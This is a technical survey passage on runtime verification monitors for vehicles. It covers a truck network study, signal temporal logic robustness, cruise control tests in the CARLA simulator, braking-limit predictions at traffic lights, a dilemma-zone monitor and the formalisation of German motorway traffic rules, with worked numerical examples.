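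The data came from robustness tests, in which test equipment intercepts messages on the network and injects its own values. A PC replayed the recorded messages on a test network rather than in a moving truck, and the monitor checked them in real time on a board with an ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded systems.

| Report | Cause | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| late heartbeat | A message arrived too late. | real violation |
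| heartbeat status 0 | The message was on time and its counter was correct, but the status bit was 0. | unclear, because the documentation does not settle whether this is allowed |
| wrong heartbeat counter | The test equipment had injected the value. | false alarm |
| forbidden change of state | The test equipment had injected the message. | false alarm |

Kane and colleagues count the first two as real violations, although they concede that the second may be a false alarm. In the two definite false alarms, the monitor's verdicts were correct for the messages on the network, but those messages did not come from the truck. The researchers suggest labelling injected messages so that the monitor can filter out the reports they cause.

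None of the six rules had a long window, so EgMon and HMon behaved identically and early verdicts made little difference. The study is good evidence that a small board can check simple rules in real time by listening to a vehicle's network, but its evidence for early verdicts comes only from the synthetic trace.

### Monitors as test judges

*Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing* (2014), by Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman, describes their experience using monitors as test oracles for a prototype vehicle. Kane's dissertation, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), covers both checking finished test logs offline and replaying network logs in real time. It also contains patterns for turning informal requirements into formulas, and a model argument that engineers can safely connect such a monitor to a vehicle.

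Eager checking matters little when a monitor judges recorded tests, because the log already contains the whole window. A harder problem is that the network carries only part of the vehicle's state, a point for which the truck study refers back to the 2014 report. For example, if no component broadcasts whether cruise control has detected the car ahead, an outside monitor cannot distinguish a failure to detect that car from a failure to brake for it.

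### Robustness: by how much a drive meets a requirement

For the requirement "the gap is at least 20 m", the monitors described so far give the same verdict at 19.9 m and at 2 m. *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties* (Ničković, 2008) illustrates this problem with two almost identical signals: one stays above zero, and the other briefly dips below it. The thesis defined signal temporal logic (STL) to check simulations of electronic circuits, and Ničković tried it on two types of computer memory.

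Robustness replaces the yes or no with a number, written $\rho$. For "the gap is at least 20 m", it is the gap minus 20 m. The definitions for longer formulas build on this:

$$\rho(\text{always}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')$$

$$\rho(\text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')$$

For "always", the robustness is the minimum over all moments in the window, and for "eventually" it is the maximum. (In continuous time, these become the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) If the gaps in a window are 26, 17 and 22 m, the robustness is −3 m for "always at least 20 m" and 6 m for "eventually at least 20 m". "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and negation reverses the sign.

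A positive value means that the signal meets the requirement, and a negative value means that it does not. At exactly zero, the result depends on whether the requirement is "at least 20 m" or "more than 20 m".

### Adaptive cruise control in CARLA

In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA* (2020), Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros used robustness to tune an experimental cruise control. They connected the CARLA simulator to RTAMT, a library that generates monitors from STL formulas. One car followed another through a simulated town with junctions, stop signs and traffic lights, and the monitor received a sample every 0.05 seconds.

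The main requirement was that the distance $d$ to the car ahead must exceed a safe distance that depends on the speeds $v_h$ of the car with cruise control and $v_p$ of the car ahead:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left\{0,\;v_hT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v_h+aT)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_p^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible ($b_{\max}$ = 9.8 m/s²) while the car behind first accelerates ($a$ = 5.4 m/s²) for the response time $T$ and then brakes gently ($b_{\min}$ = 2.9 m/s²). Zapridou and colleagues set $T$ to one simulation step, 0.05 seconds. If both cars drive at 50 km/h, the safe distance is about 25 m.

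They compared two settings of the controller, which determines throttle and brake from the difference between target speed and actual speed. The proportional term reacts to the current difference, the integral term to the difference accumulated over time, and the derivative term to how fast the difference is changing.

| Setting | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
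| A | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 | strong violation on stopping at the second traffic light, and a violation lasting more than 300 steps (15 s) while waiting for green |
| B | 2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | slight violation at the same light, quickly corrected |

A monitor with three verdicts would return "violating" for both settings. The robustness values show that B comes much closer to meeting the requirement, which an engineer needs to know when tuning a controller. Zapridou and colleagues found the same problem with A in further runs, whenever the cars stopped for long. However, the comparison is not strict, because the red lights differed slightly in duration between the two scenarios.

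A violation during the wait at the light is hard to reconcile with the formula. The safe distance for two stationary cars is only about 2 cm, so a violation would mean that the cars were almost touching, and the paper does not mention a collision. Perhaps the implementation used a larger minimum distance.

Two further requirements came from earlier work on cruise control:

- The car ahead must not be more than 1.5 m/s faster, unless it is out of range or the car behind has slowed for a stop sign or red light. The simulated car broke this rule after stop signs and when lights turned green, because the car ahead had already moved off.
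- The car must not brake harder than a certain limit, unless the car ahead has itself been braking harder than that. The simulated car always met this requirement, at times only narrowly.

Zapridou and colleagues consider violations of the speed rule a normal part of driving that does not count against the system. If so, the rule is too strict, and a time limit for catching up would express the intention better. The rule also shows a weakness of robustness, which gives an "or" the largest of its parts' values. Here one value is a difference in speed and another is a distance in metres, so a high result may mean only that the car ahead is far away.

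Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a remedy for this, now part of the library. The engineer marks some variables, such as the other car's behaviour, as inputs and the rest as outputs of the system. The robustness of the outputs becomes infinite if the requirement holds only because nothing has triggered it.

### How RTAMT handles the future

RTAMT's online monitor calculates how far into the future a formula can reach, then shifts the whole formula back by that time, a step called *pastification*. For example, "if the gap is too short, it is sufficient at some moment within the next 5 seconds" becomes "if the gap was too short 5 seconds ago, it has been sufficient at some moment since". The new formula refers only to the past, so the monitor can calculate its exact robustness at every sample, but each result applies to the situation 5 seconds earlier.

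The delay had no effect in the CARLA study, because all three requirements refer only to the present and the past. If the speed rule had allowed 10 seconds for catching up, the monitor would have reported even an immediate success 10 seconds late. The study also did not test whether the monitor can keep pace with a moving car, because the simulator paused while the monitor calculated.

### Upper and lower bounds on the final value

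*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) combines robustness with early verdicts. After each sample, the monitor calculates an interval containing every robustness value the complete run could still have, from that of the worst possible continuation to that of the best.

- If both bounds are positive, the prefix is satisfying.
- If both are negative, the prefix is violating.
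- If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive, the prefix is inconclusive.

An example requirement is "keep the gap at 20 m or more for 10 seconds", with the gap sampled once per second. Another car cuts in just before the sample at 5 seconds.

| Time | Gap | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 32 m | −20 m | 12 m | inconclusive |
| 4 s | 26 m | −20 m | 6 m | inconclusive |
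| 5 s | 17 m | −20 m | −3 m | violating |
| 6 s | 15 m | −20 m | −5 m | violating |
| 10 s | 24 m | −5 m | −5 m | violating |

The upper bound is the smallest gap so far minus 20 m, because no later sample can raise the minimum. The lower bound stays at −20 m until the window closes, since the gap could still shrink to zero. At 5 seconds the upper bound becomes negative, so the violation is certain, although it is not yet known that its final size will be 5 m. If the gap had never fallen below 26 m, the interval would have run from −20 to 6 m until the last sample, and the satisfying verdict would have come only at 10 seconds. A limit on how quickly the gap can shrink would raise the lower bound and might allow that verdict earlier.

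For "restore the gap within 10 seconds", by contrast, the largest gap so far sets the lower bound, which becomes positive as soon as the gap exceeds 20 m.

The monitor calculates the interval part by part, from the simplest statements up to the whole formula. For each part it keeps a list of intervals and updates only those that a new sample affects. An "always" without a time limit needs just one stored interval, which contains the worst value so far.

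This calculation can give an interval that is too wide, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it is always exact. Suppose one rule requires a truck to be at least 30 m behind the truck ahead at the end of the window, and a platoon rule requires it to be at most 20 m behind. Every possible gap breaks at least one of the rules by 5 m or more, so the exact upper bound for both together is −5 m and the verdict should be "violating" from the start. But with a sensor range of 0 to 100 m, the separate upper bounds are 70 m and 20 m. The calculation takes the smaller, 20 m, so the verdict stays inconclusive until the window ends. An interval that is too wide can delay a conclusive verdict but never makes it wrong. Monitors that wait for an informative prefix have the same delay.

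### How much simulation time early verdicts save

Deshmukh and colleagues measured the savings in two sets of simulations. The first used a model of a diesel engine's air system, which takes five seconds of computing to simulate one second of operation. The second came from an online course in which a program grades students' robot controllers. In both, the simulation stopped as soon as the monitor reached a conclusive verdict. The table lists four of the 14 experiments.

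| Experiment | Runs | Stopped early | Time without early stopping | Time with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engine: limit on overshoot, first setting | 1,000 | 801 | 33.4 h | 26.2 h |
| engine: limit on overshoot, third setting | 1,000 | 0 | 33.4 h | 33.4 h |
| robot: "avoid_right" test | 1,778 | 583 | 296 min | 226 min |
| robot: "what_hill" test | 1,556 | 71 | 259 min | 253 min |

In the first row, four fifths of the runs stopped early, but the total time fell by only 22%, so many of the verdicts must have come late in the run. The paper reports savings of more than 10% in most cases, but its figures exceed 10% in only six of the 14 experiments.

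The monitor usually took less than 1% of the simulation time, but in the "what_hill" test it took about 25 minutes of computing to save six minutes of simulation. Early stopping is therefore most worthwhile when the simulation is slow, the formula takes little computation to evaluate, and many runs fail well before the end.

### What later tools have changed

Later tools have removed some of the limits of these vehicle studies. One limit of the interval method is that the upper bound for "always" can never rise. In the cut-in example, the bound stays negative after 5 seconds whether the car restores the gap or drives dangerously close for the rest of the window. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) addresses this with monitors that determine whether the current moment is a cause of the violation.

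Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) went beyond passive listening with RV-ECU, a platform that checks safety rules on a vehicle's network and can respond to a violation with a recovery action. A compiler translates the rules into monitoring code and proves the translation correct. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* describes a new version of R2U2, a monitor for rules with bounded time windows. The researchers rewrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, proved its operators correct, and reduced its delay and memory use.

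Researchers have also moved their monitors from simulators and replayed logs to physical vehicles. Radic (2023) used RTAMT in a student project on emergency braking with a small research vehicle. The two-hour run of *SENTIL* on a Raspberry Pi, described in the first section, took place on public roads. Some of SENTIL's formulas nested operators up to ten levels deep, far deeper than the heartbeat rules on the truck.

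The truck and CARLA studies both assumed that the monitor would be given quantities such as the gap or the speed. In a car that relies on cameras, those quantities come from a perception system that may be wrong. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, therefore monitor the output of object detection and tracking programs, an approach they also tested in CARLA.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does not use such quantities. A neural network turns each sensor observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor measures its distance from the embedding of a target observation. If the distance is below a threshold, the corresponding statement counts as true, and the usual temporal operators can be applied to it. In a simulated navigation task with a simple car, the verdicts agreed closely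 with those of a monitor that had access to the car's true position. However, a threshold that misses fewer events also produces more false reports.

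## Approaching a traffic light: using braking limits to decide sooner

The interval monitor in the previous section had to allow for any gap within sensor range, even one that shrinks from 32 m to zero between two samples, which no car can do. Physical limits matter even more at a traffic light, because a car loses the ability to stop in time well before it reaches the line. A monitor that includes the braking limit can return "violating" at that moment instead of when the car crosses the line.

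### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The requirement is that on this approach it does not cross the stop line while the light is red. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the driving software requests them, and they slow the car by at most 5 m/s². With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking limit $b$, the car needs

$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}=15\cdot 0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\cdot 5}=7.5+22.5=30\text{ m}$$

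to stop. At 25 m from the line it is therefore too late. If the software requests full braking at that point, the car covers 7.5 m before the brakes act and the other 17.5 m in a further 1.6 seconds. It crosses the line after about 2.1 seconds, still moving at 7 m/s. As long as the light stays red, every continuation that the car can carry out breaks the requirement, so the prefix is already violating.

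A monitor without the braking limit must treat an instant stop as possible. The table compares monitors with and without the limit for a car that starts 40 m from the line and never brakes, with ten samples per second and a light that is certain to stay red.

| Time | Distance to the line | Without the braking limit | With the braking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 31 m | inconclusive | inconclusive |
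| 0.7 s | 29.5 m | inconclusive | violating |
| 1.0 s | 25 m | inconclusive | violating |
| 2.6 s | 1 m | inconclusive | violating |
| 2.7 s | 0.5 m past the line | violating | violating |

The braking limit lets the monitor reach its verdict two seconds earlier. By definition, the car can no longer avoid crossing at that point, but full braking from 25 m would still halve its speed at the line.

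The monitor also needs the brake command as an input. If the software had requested full braking 0.4 seconds before the car reached the 25 m mark, the brakes would act 0.1 seconds after the car passed the mark, and the car would stop 1 m before the line. A monitor that receives only position and speed has to allow for such a request, so it can't decide until the car is less than 22.5 m away.

### What the light may do next

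If the car brakes fully from 25 m, it reaches the line after 2.1 seconds, and any other way of driving gets it there sooner. The verdict at 25 m therefore depends on how the light can change in those 2.1 seconds.

| Information about the light | Verdict at 25 m | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It stays red for at least 2.1 s. | violating | The car crosses on red however it drives. |
| It is red and may turn green at any moment. | inconclusive | It may turn green before the car arrives. |
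| It is amber and turns red in 1.9 s. | inconclusive | At constant speed the car crosses after 1.7 s, on amber. With full braking it crosses on red. |
| It is amber and turns red in 3 s. | satisfying | The car crosses before red however it drives. |

The same position and speed can lead to any of the three verdicts. In the last row, the braking limit lets the monitor give a *satisfying* verdict sooner, because a car that cannot stop is certain to cross in time.

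Without information about the light's timing, the monitor has to wait until the car crosses the line. But in many countries the light shows red and amber together before it turns green. If that phase lasts one second, a light that still shows plain red will stay red for at least another second. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, the monitor could then return "violating" about 14 m before the line.

### When the braking limit is wrong

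The 5 m/s² in the example is an assumption, and the actual limit depends on the tyres, the road and the weather.

| Braking limit in the monitor | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Verdict at 40 m | Verdict at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 45 m | violating | violating |
| 5 m/s² | 30 m | inconclusive | violating |
| 8 m/s² | 21.6 m | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Using a braking limit that is too low can make the monitor's verdict wrong. If the monitor uses 5 m/s² but the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it returns "violating" at 25 m, although the car can still stop with 3 m to spare. Using a limit that is too high only delays the verdict. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the same monitor returns "inconclusive" at 40 m, although the car can no longer stop, and it reports the violation once the distance falls below 30 m.

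Engineers should therefore use two different braking limits. They should assume the hardest braking the car could ever achieve to make a "violating" verdict reliable, and the weakest to make a warning come in time. Zapridou and colleagues did the latter when they calculated a safe following distance with gentle braking.

### Verdicts relative to a model

The general form of this idea comes from Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*. Let $M$ be the set of runs that a model of the system allows, and let $L$ again be the set of runs that meet the requirement. A prefix $u$ is satisfying relative to $M$ if $u\sigma\in L$ for every continuation $\sigma$ with $u\sigma\in M$. It is violating relative to $M$ if $u\sigma\notin L$ for every such continuation, and inconclusive otherwise.

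If $M$ contains every possible sequence, these are the ordinary definitions. If $M$ contains exactly the runs of the real system, finding the verdict before the first step means checking whether the system always meets the requirement. This is the model-checking problem, so monitoring takes at least as much computation as model checking. Leucker recommends something in between, an *over-approximation*, which allows every run of the real system and possibly some others. The extra runs can delay a verdict but never make it wrong. A model with a braking limit of 5 m/s² is an over-approximation of a car that brakes at 3 m/s², but not of one that brakes at 8 m/s².

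The LTL₃ construction needs one additional step, in which the program combines each Büchi automaton with the model so that the pair can make a transition only if both can. The program then marks the states from which the model allows an accepting path. The rest of the construction stays the same, but the finished monitor can be exponentially larger than the model.

Tian's thesis, *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (2022), proves that this form of monitoring is as hard as model checking. For systems with infinitely many states, which include any model with real-valued positions and speeds, no algorithm can decide every case. The traffic light example avoids this problem because a formula for the stopping distance replaces the search through continuations. The same was true of the car waiting behind an obstacle, where a limit on acceleration brought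 the verdict forward from 45 to about 41 seconds.

An older form of predictive semantics uses the next few inputs, which are known for certain, instead of a model. As Tian explains, an analysis of the program's code supplies these inputs, and the monitor evaluates the prefix as if it had already read them. For the car, the equivalent is the 0.5-second reaction time, during which an unbraked car is certain to continue at 15 m/s. Using only this information, the monitor would reach its verdict 7.5 m before the line, compared with 30 m for the full braking model.

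### When a run breaks the assumption

Suppose the monitor returns "violating" at 25 m because of the 5 m/s² braking limit, but the car then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops. The prefix now has no continuation in the model. It meets the definitions of both "satisfying" and "violating" above, because no continuation could contradict either.

Tian therefore adds a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", and Leucker's later slides, *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, include a similar one. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a separate program to reject out-of-model runs before they reach the monitor. Bollig and *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez) also define verdicts relative to a model or an assumption, but have no verdict for such runs.

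| Approach | What it assumes | What the monitor computes | If the run breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leucker, first version | The model allows every run of the real system. | the verdict over all continuations in the model | The result is undefined. |
| Leucker, later version | the same | the same | It returns a fourth value. |
| Tian | The system normally follows the model. Some signals may be hidden. | the verdict over all runs in the model that fit the observations | It returns "out-of-model". |
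| Kallwies and colleagues | A stated condition holds at every step of a finite run. Some inputs may be uncertain. | whether the requirement holds at the current step | No possible state remains, and the conditions for "true" and "false" both hold. |
| Bollig | The observations come from a run of the model. Some signals may be hidden. | what an observer can infer about the requirement | The definition does not cover this case. |
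| Ferrando and colleagues | The system follows its design model. | the verdict over all continuations in the model | It returns "rejected". |

With a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", a conclusive verdict can change to "out-of-model" but still cannot turn into its opposite or return to "inconclusive". For the car, this change happens as soon as the monitor receives a deceleration above 5 m/s². The earlier "violating" verdict was wrong, and the new one at least indicates that the braking limit caused the error. The new verdict comes only after the car has exceeded the limit, so it doesn't help a system that has already acted on the first one.

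Tian warns that writing the assumption into the requirement can give different verdicts from keeping it separate. Suppose the requirement becomes "if the car never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it does not cross on red". An ordinary monitor must allow for the car braking at 20 m/s² later, which would make the "if" part false and the whole sentence true. The monitor would therefore return "inconclusive" at 25 m, and would still return it after the car had crossed on red. Joining the two parts with "and" does produce the early violating verdict, but the monitor then gives the same verdict for a car that runs a red light and for one that brakes harder than 5 m/s².

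### Physical limits and intended behaviour

A model can describe what a system is able to do or what its designers want it to do. Ferrando and colleagues use the second kind for a simulated rover that measures radiation at several points in a nuclear store. In their model, the rover must return to the entrance and abort its mission after any reading above the lowest level. As soon as such a reading arrives, the monitor can give three verdicts before the rover has aborted:

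- "The mission is eventually completed" is violating.
- "High radiation always leads to an abort" is satisfying.
- "The rover visits all five inspection points" is violating if it has not yet visited one of them.

The first and third verdicts help an operator who has to plan another visit. The second is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the assumption that the rover behaves as designed. The program that rejects runs outside the model checks that assumption.

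At a traffic light, a monitor using a model of a car that always brakes in time would return "satisfying" for "do not cross on red" before the car had moved. A braking limit leaves open whether the software will brake at all, so it is the better assumption for checking the software's decisions.

### Hidden signals and repeated approaches

A model can also make up for missing measurements. In Tian's main example, bottles on an assembly line receive one ingredient at each of two stations and must be full when they reach the third position. The monitor cannot observe faults at the stations directly. But if a bottle leaves the first station without its ingredient, then according to the model the ingredient cannot appear later, so the monitor reports the violation before the bottle reaches the third position. Similarly, a monitor in a car could detect a brake fault when a brake command produces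 no deceleration.

Kallwies and colleagues measured how much an assumption helps when inputs are missing. They generated three random traces of 1,000 steps with two signals, *p* and *q*, and assumed that at least one signal is true at every step. The table shows how many steps received a conclusive verdict.

| Trace | No assumption | With the assumption | With the assumption, *p* hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
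| 1 | 993 | 995 | 311 |
| 2 | 986 | 988 | 307 |
| 3 | 992 | 993 | 286 |

With complete inputs, the assumption added only one or two verdicts per trace. With *p* hidden, the monitor using the assumption returned around 300 verdicts, whereas a traditional monitor for the same language would have returned none. All of these verdicts were "true", so the monitor missed every violation. The example is artificial, and the benefit of an assumption depends heavily on how closely it relates to the requirement.

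The verdicts in that experiment concern the current step, not the whole run. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues call this *recurrent* monitoring in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, as opposed to *initial* monitoring, which judges the run from its first step. A car that crosses one red light has permanently violated "never cross on red", so an initial monitor will report a violation at the next light whatever the car does there. A recurrent monitor returns a new verdict at each step and can calculate how many steps away the nearest possible violation is. Tian achieves something similar with a reset, which starts a new evaluation but keeps what the monitor has inferred from earlier observations. A monitor restarted from scratch would lose any evidence of a brake fault from the previous light.

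### A monitor for the dilemma zone

A car that is approaching a light when it turns amber has to choose between stopping and driving on. The Vienna Convention, on which most traffic law in continental Europe is based, forbids crossing on amber unless the car can't stop safely. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for this choice. It compares the car's distance from the line with two others:

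- $X_C$ is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely.
- $X_0$ is the greatest distance from which it can still get across before the light turns red.

If $X_0$ is smaller than $X_C$, a car between the two is in the *dilemma zone*, too close to stop safely and too far away to cross in time. If $X_0$ is larger, a car between them can either stop safely or cross in time. The following example uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, gentle braking at 3 m/s² and an amber phase of 3 seconds. For simplicity, it treats a car as having crossed when it reaches the line.

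| Speed | $X_C$ | $X_0$ | Between the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 21.7 m | 30 m | The car can stop or drive on. |
| 54 km/h | 45 m | 45 m | The two distances coincide. |
| 72 km/h | 76.7 m | 60 m | The car is in the dilemma zone. |

The monitor has three rules:

1. If the light is red or amber and the distance equals $X_C$, the car must begin gentle braking at the next step.
2. If the light has just turned from green to amber and the car is in the dilemma zone, it must begin emergency braking.
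3. If the light has just turned amber and the distance is at most $X_0$, the car must drive on.

The second rule makes sense only if $X_C$ is calculated for gentle braking. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so emergency braking can stop it before the line from anywhere in the dilemma zone between 60 and 76.7 m. If $X_C$ were calculated for the hardest possible braking, no car in the zone could stop before the line.

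The first and third rules also overlap. At 36 km/h, a car exactly 21.7 m away when the light turns amber must brake under the first and drive on under the third.

### How its verdicts compare with the formal ones

Aniculaesei and Elhajji write the rules as LTL formulas, but they translate them into code by hand instead of generating a monitor. The program marks the current situation as valid or invalid, and the result determines whether the car continues normally, brakes gently or makes an emergency stop. The program has no "inconclusive" verdict, and an invalid situation can become valid again at the next step. This makes it closer to recurrent monitoring than to a monitor with three permanent verdicts.

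The two distances contain a simple model of the car, so the monitor takes into account what the car can still do, as predictive semantics requires. But its "invalid" verdict differs from the formal "violating" verdict. A car in the dilemma zone at 72 km/h can still stop with emergency braking, so the formal verdict on "do not cross on red" is inconclusive. The monitor's "invalid" is more useful for triggering the brakes, since a formally violating verdict would come too late to prevent the crossing.

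The code also differs from the formulas. The first formula applies only when the distance is exactly $X_C$, which a sampled measurement will rarely equal, whereas the code checks whether the distance is at least $X_C$, with a small tolerance. This is better because a car 25 m from a red light at 15 m/s would otherwise fall under none of the three rules. For the second rule, the published code marks the situation as valid inside the dilemma zone and starts emergency braking when it is not valid, which is the wrong way round if taken literally. An automatically generated monitor would avoid such translation errors.

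### What the simulations showed

Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in AirSim, a vehicle simulator. An image-recognition program found the traffic lights in the camera picture, and lidar supplied the distance. They used a manual driving system in place of the autonomous one.

In the first experiment, the car made 100 runs towards a red light on a straight road, at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h. It obeyed the light every time, and the monitor typically reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. At 15 m/s, the car travels at most 1 m in that time. These runs show that the system can detect a red light and stop the car, but they are weak evidence about the dilemma zone. Testing that would require varying the car's distance from the light when green turns to amber, but the researchers varied only the speed, throttle and brake inputs. They also report no runs without the monitor, so it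 is unclear how many violations it prevented.

The second experiment tested detection once at each of 27 distances between 1 and 85 m. The monitor found the relevant light every time up to 76 m and never beyond that. This range is ample for hard braking from 70 km/h, which takes about 47 m with the limits used earlier. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² from the same speed takes about 73 m, which leaves almost no margin, although Aniculaesei and Elhajji consider the range ample.

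The measured distances were within 0.4 m of the true ones, whereas changing the braking limit from 5 to 3 m/s² moves the last possible braking point by 15 m. A good estimate of the road surface would therefore help this monitor more than a more precise distance sensor.

Distinguishing the relevant light from its neighbours was harder:

| Distance to the light | Irrelevant lights that the monitor took for relevant ones |
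|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 1–2 |
| 10–20 m | 2–3 |
| below 10 m | 3–4 |

At 54 km/h this matters less, because the car has to begin braking at least 30 m from the line. At 30 km/h, it can wait to brake until it is 11 to 16 m away, depending on how hard it brakes, and at that distance the monitor confuses two or three other lights with the car's own. A red light for a neighbouring lane could then trigger an emergency stop when the car's own light is green. The monitor also relies on detecting the change from green to amber, because its second and third rules apply only at that step. Aniculaesei and Elhajji leave missed changes, bad weather and tests on a real vehicle to future work.

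## Traffic law on motorways and on a test car: when a violation begins

A car that runs a red light breaks the law when it crosses the line, but other traffic rules are less clear about when a violation begins. German law lets drivers stay out of the right lane when traffic is dense, but Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found no density value that an automated vehicle could use. Chinese law forbids lane changes that impede other vehicles, without defining "impede". When another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the driver behind has not yet done anything wrong, because restoring the gap takes time.

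A monitor reads positions and speeds, so someone has to turn each vague term in a traffic rule into a number, and that number determines when the monitor reaches a verdict. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) did this with a theorem prover. They wrote the rules in abstract terms, made each term concrete in a verified way, and generated the monitoring code from the result.

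### From the German road code to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich formalised a set of motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They drew on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They explain that traffic rules are imprecise so that courts can decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so it can apply exact rules.

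They first collected the legal sources for a rule, then restated it precisely in ordinary language, defined the conditions it mentions, and combined these into an MTL formula. Lawyers can check the interpretation in the restatement without reading any logic.

Their safe-distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if that vehicle stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has $t_c = 3$ seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore it:

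$$\mathrm{G}\Big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{in front}\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in}\wedge\mathrm{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big)\Rightarrow\text{safe distance}\Big)$$

Two operators refer to the past. P ("previously") means a condition held at the previous sample, and O ("once") means it held at some moment within the stated time. "Cut-in now, but not at the previous sample" is true only when a cut-in begins, so the part with O is true for three seconds from that moment.

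| Condition | When it is true |
|---|---|
| same lane | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common. |
| in front | The other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper. |
| cut-in | The other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including one of the car's, and points towards the car's lane from the side. |
| safe distance | The gap between the bumpers is larger than $d_{\text{safe}}$. |

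The safe distance depends on the speed $v$ of the car and the speed $v_o$ of the vehicle ahead:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}$$

The first term is the distance the car covers during its reaction time $t_d$, the second is its braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues set $t_d$ to 0.3 seconds, $b$ to 10 m/s² and $b_o$ to 10.5 m/s². Because the vehicle ahead brakes harder, the gap during an emergency stop is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. Comparing the stopping positions is therefore enough.

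If both vehicles drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is only 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 m. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32 m. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 m.

### Three seconds to recover

In the following example, two cars drive at 30 m/s, and the monitor takes ten samples per second. At 2 seconds, one car starts to cut in 8 m ahead of the other. In one run, the car behind slows to 29 m/s between 3 and 4 seconds. In the other run, it stays at 30 m/s.

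| Time | Gap and safe distance if the car slows | Verdict | Gap and safe distance if it does not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s | rule does not apply | inconclusive | rule does not apply | inconclusive |
| 2.0 s | 8.0 m, 11.1 m | inconclusive | 8.0 m, 11.1 m | inconclusive |
| 4.0 s | 8.5 m, 7.9 m | inconclusive | 8.0 m, 11.1 m | inconclusive |
| 5.0 s | 9.5 m, 7.9 m | inconclusive | 8.0 m, 11.1 m | inconclusive |
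| 5.1 s | 9.6 m, 7.9 m | inconclusive | 8.0 m, 11.1 m | violating |

With the allowance, only the car that fails to respond commits a violation, which begins at 5.1 seconds. The car that slows commits none, but it never gets a satisfying verdict either. Without the allowance, the monitor would judge both runs "violating" at 2 seconds because of something the other driver did.

Slowing by only 1 m/s is enough because it shortens the safe distance by about 3 m. A physical model of the car would therefore help much less here than at a traffic light. Hard braking could restore the safe distance in about a tenth of a second, so even with the reaction time included, the model would let the monitor decide less than half a second earlier.

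Because of how a cut-in is defined, a slow, wavering lane change could postpone the verdict for longer than intended. If the other car straddles the line, straightens for one sample and then turns in again, the formula counts a new cut-in and the three seconds start again.

### Rules about the past and rules about the future

The recovery time could also have been written as a rule about the future: "whenever another car cuts in, the gap is safe again within 3 seconds". A monitor would then be unable to decide whether the rule held at the cut-in until the gap recovered or the 3 seconds ran out. In the Munich formula, everything after the "always" refers to the present or the past, so the monitor can decide at each sample whether the car is obeying the rule at that moment. It doesn't need a conversion like RTAMT's, which would delay its verdicts.

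If a car never restores the gap, a monitor reaches the violating verdict at almost the same time under both versions. But a single sample with a safe gap satisfies the future version, even if the car then closes up again, while the past version requires a safe gap at every sample after the three seconds.

Another Munich rule does depend on future events. A car must not move into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the motorway. The formula expresses "about to join" as "eventually on the main carriageway". Suppose the car moves into the rightmost lane at 12 seconds and the other vehicle joins at 15. The monitor can't report a violation until 15 seconds, because until then the other vehicle might still stay on the ramp.

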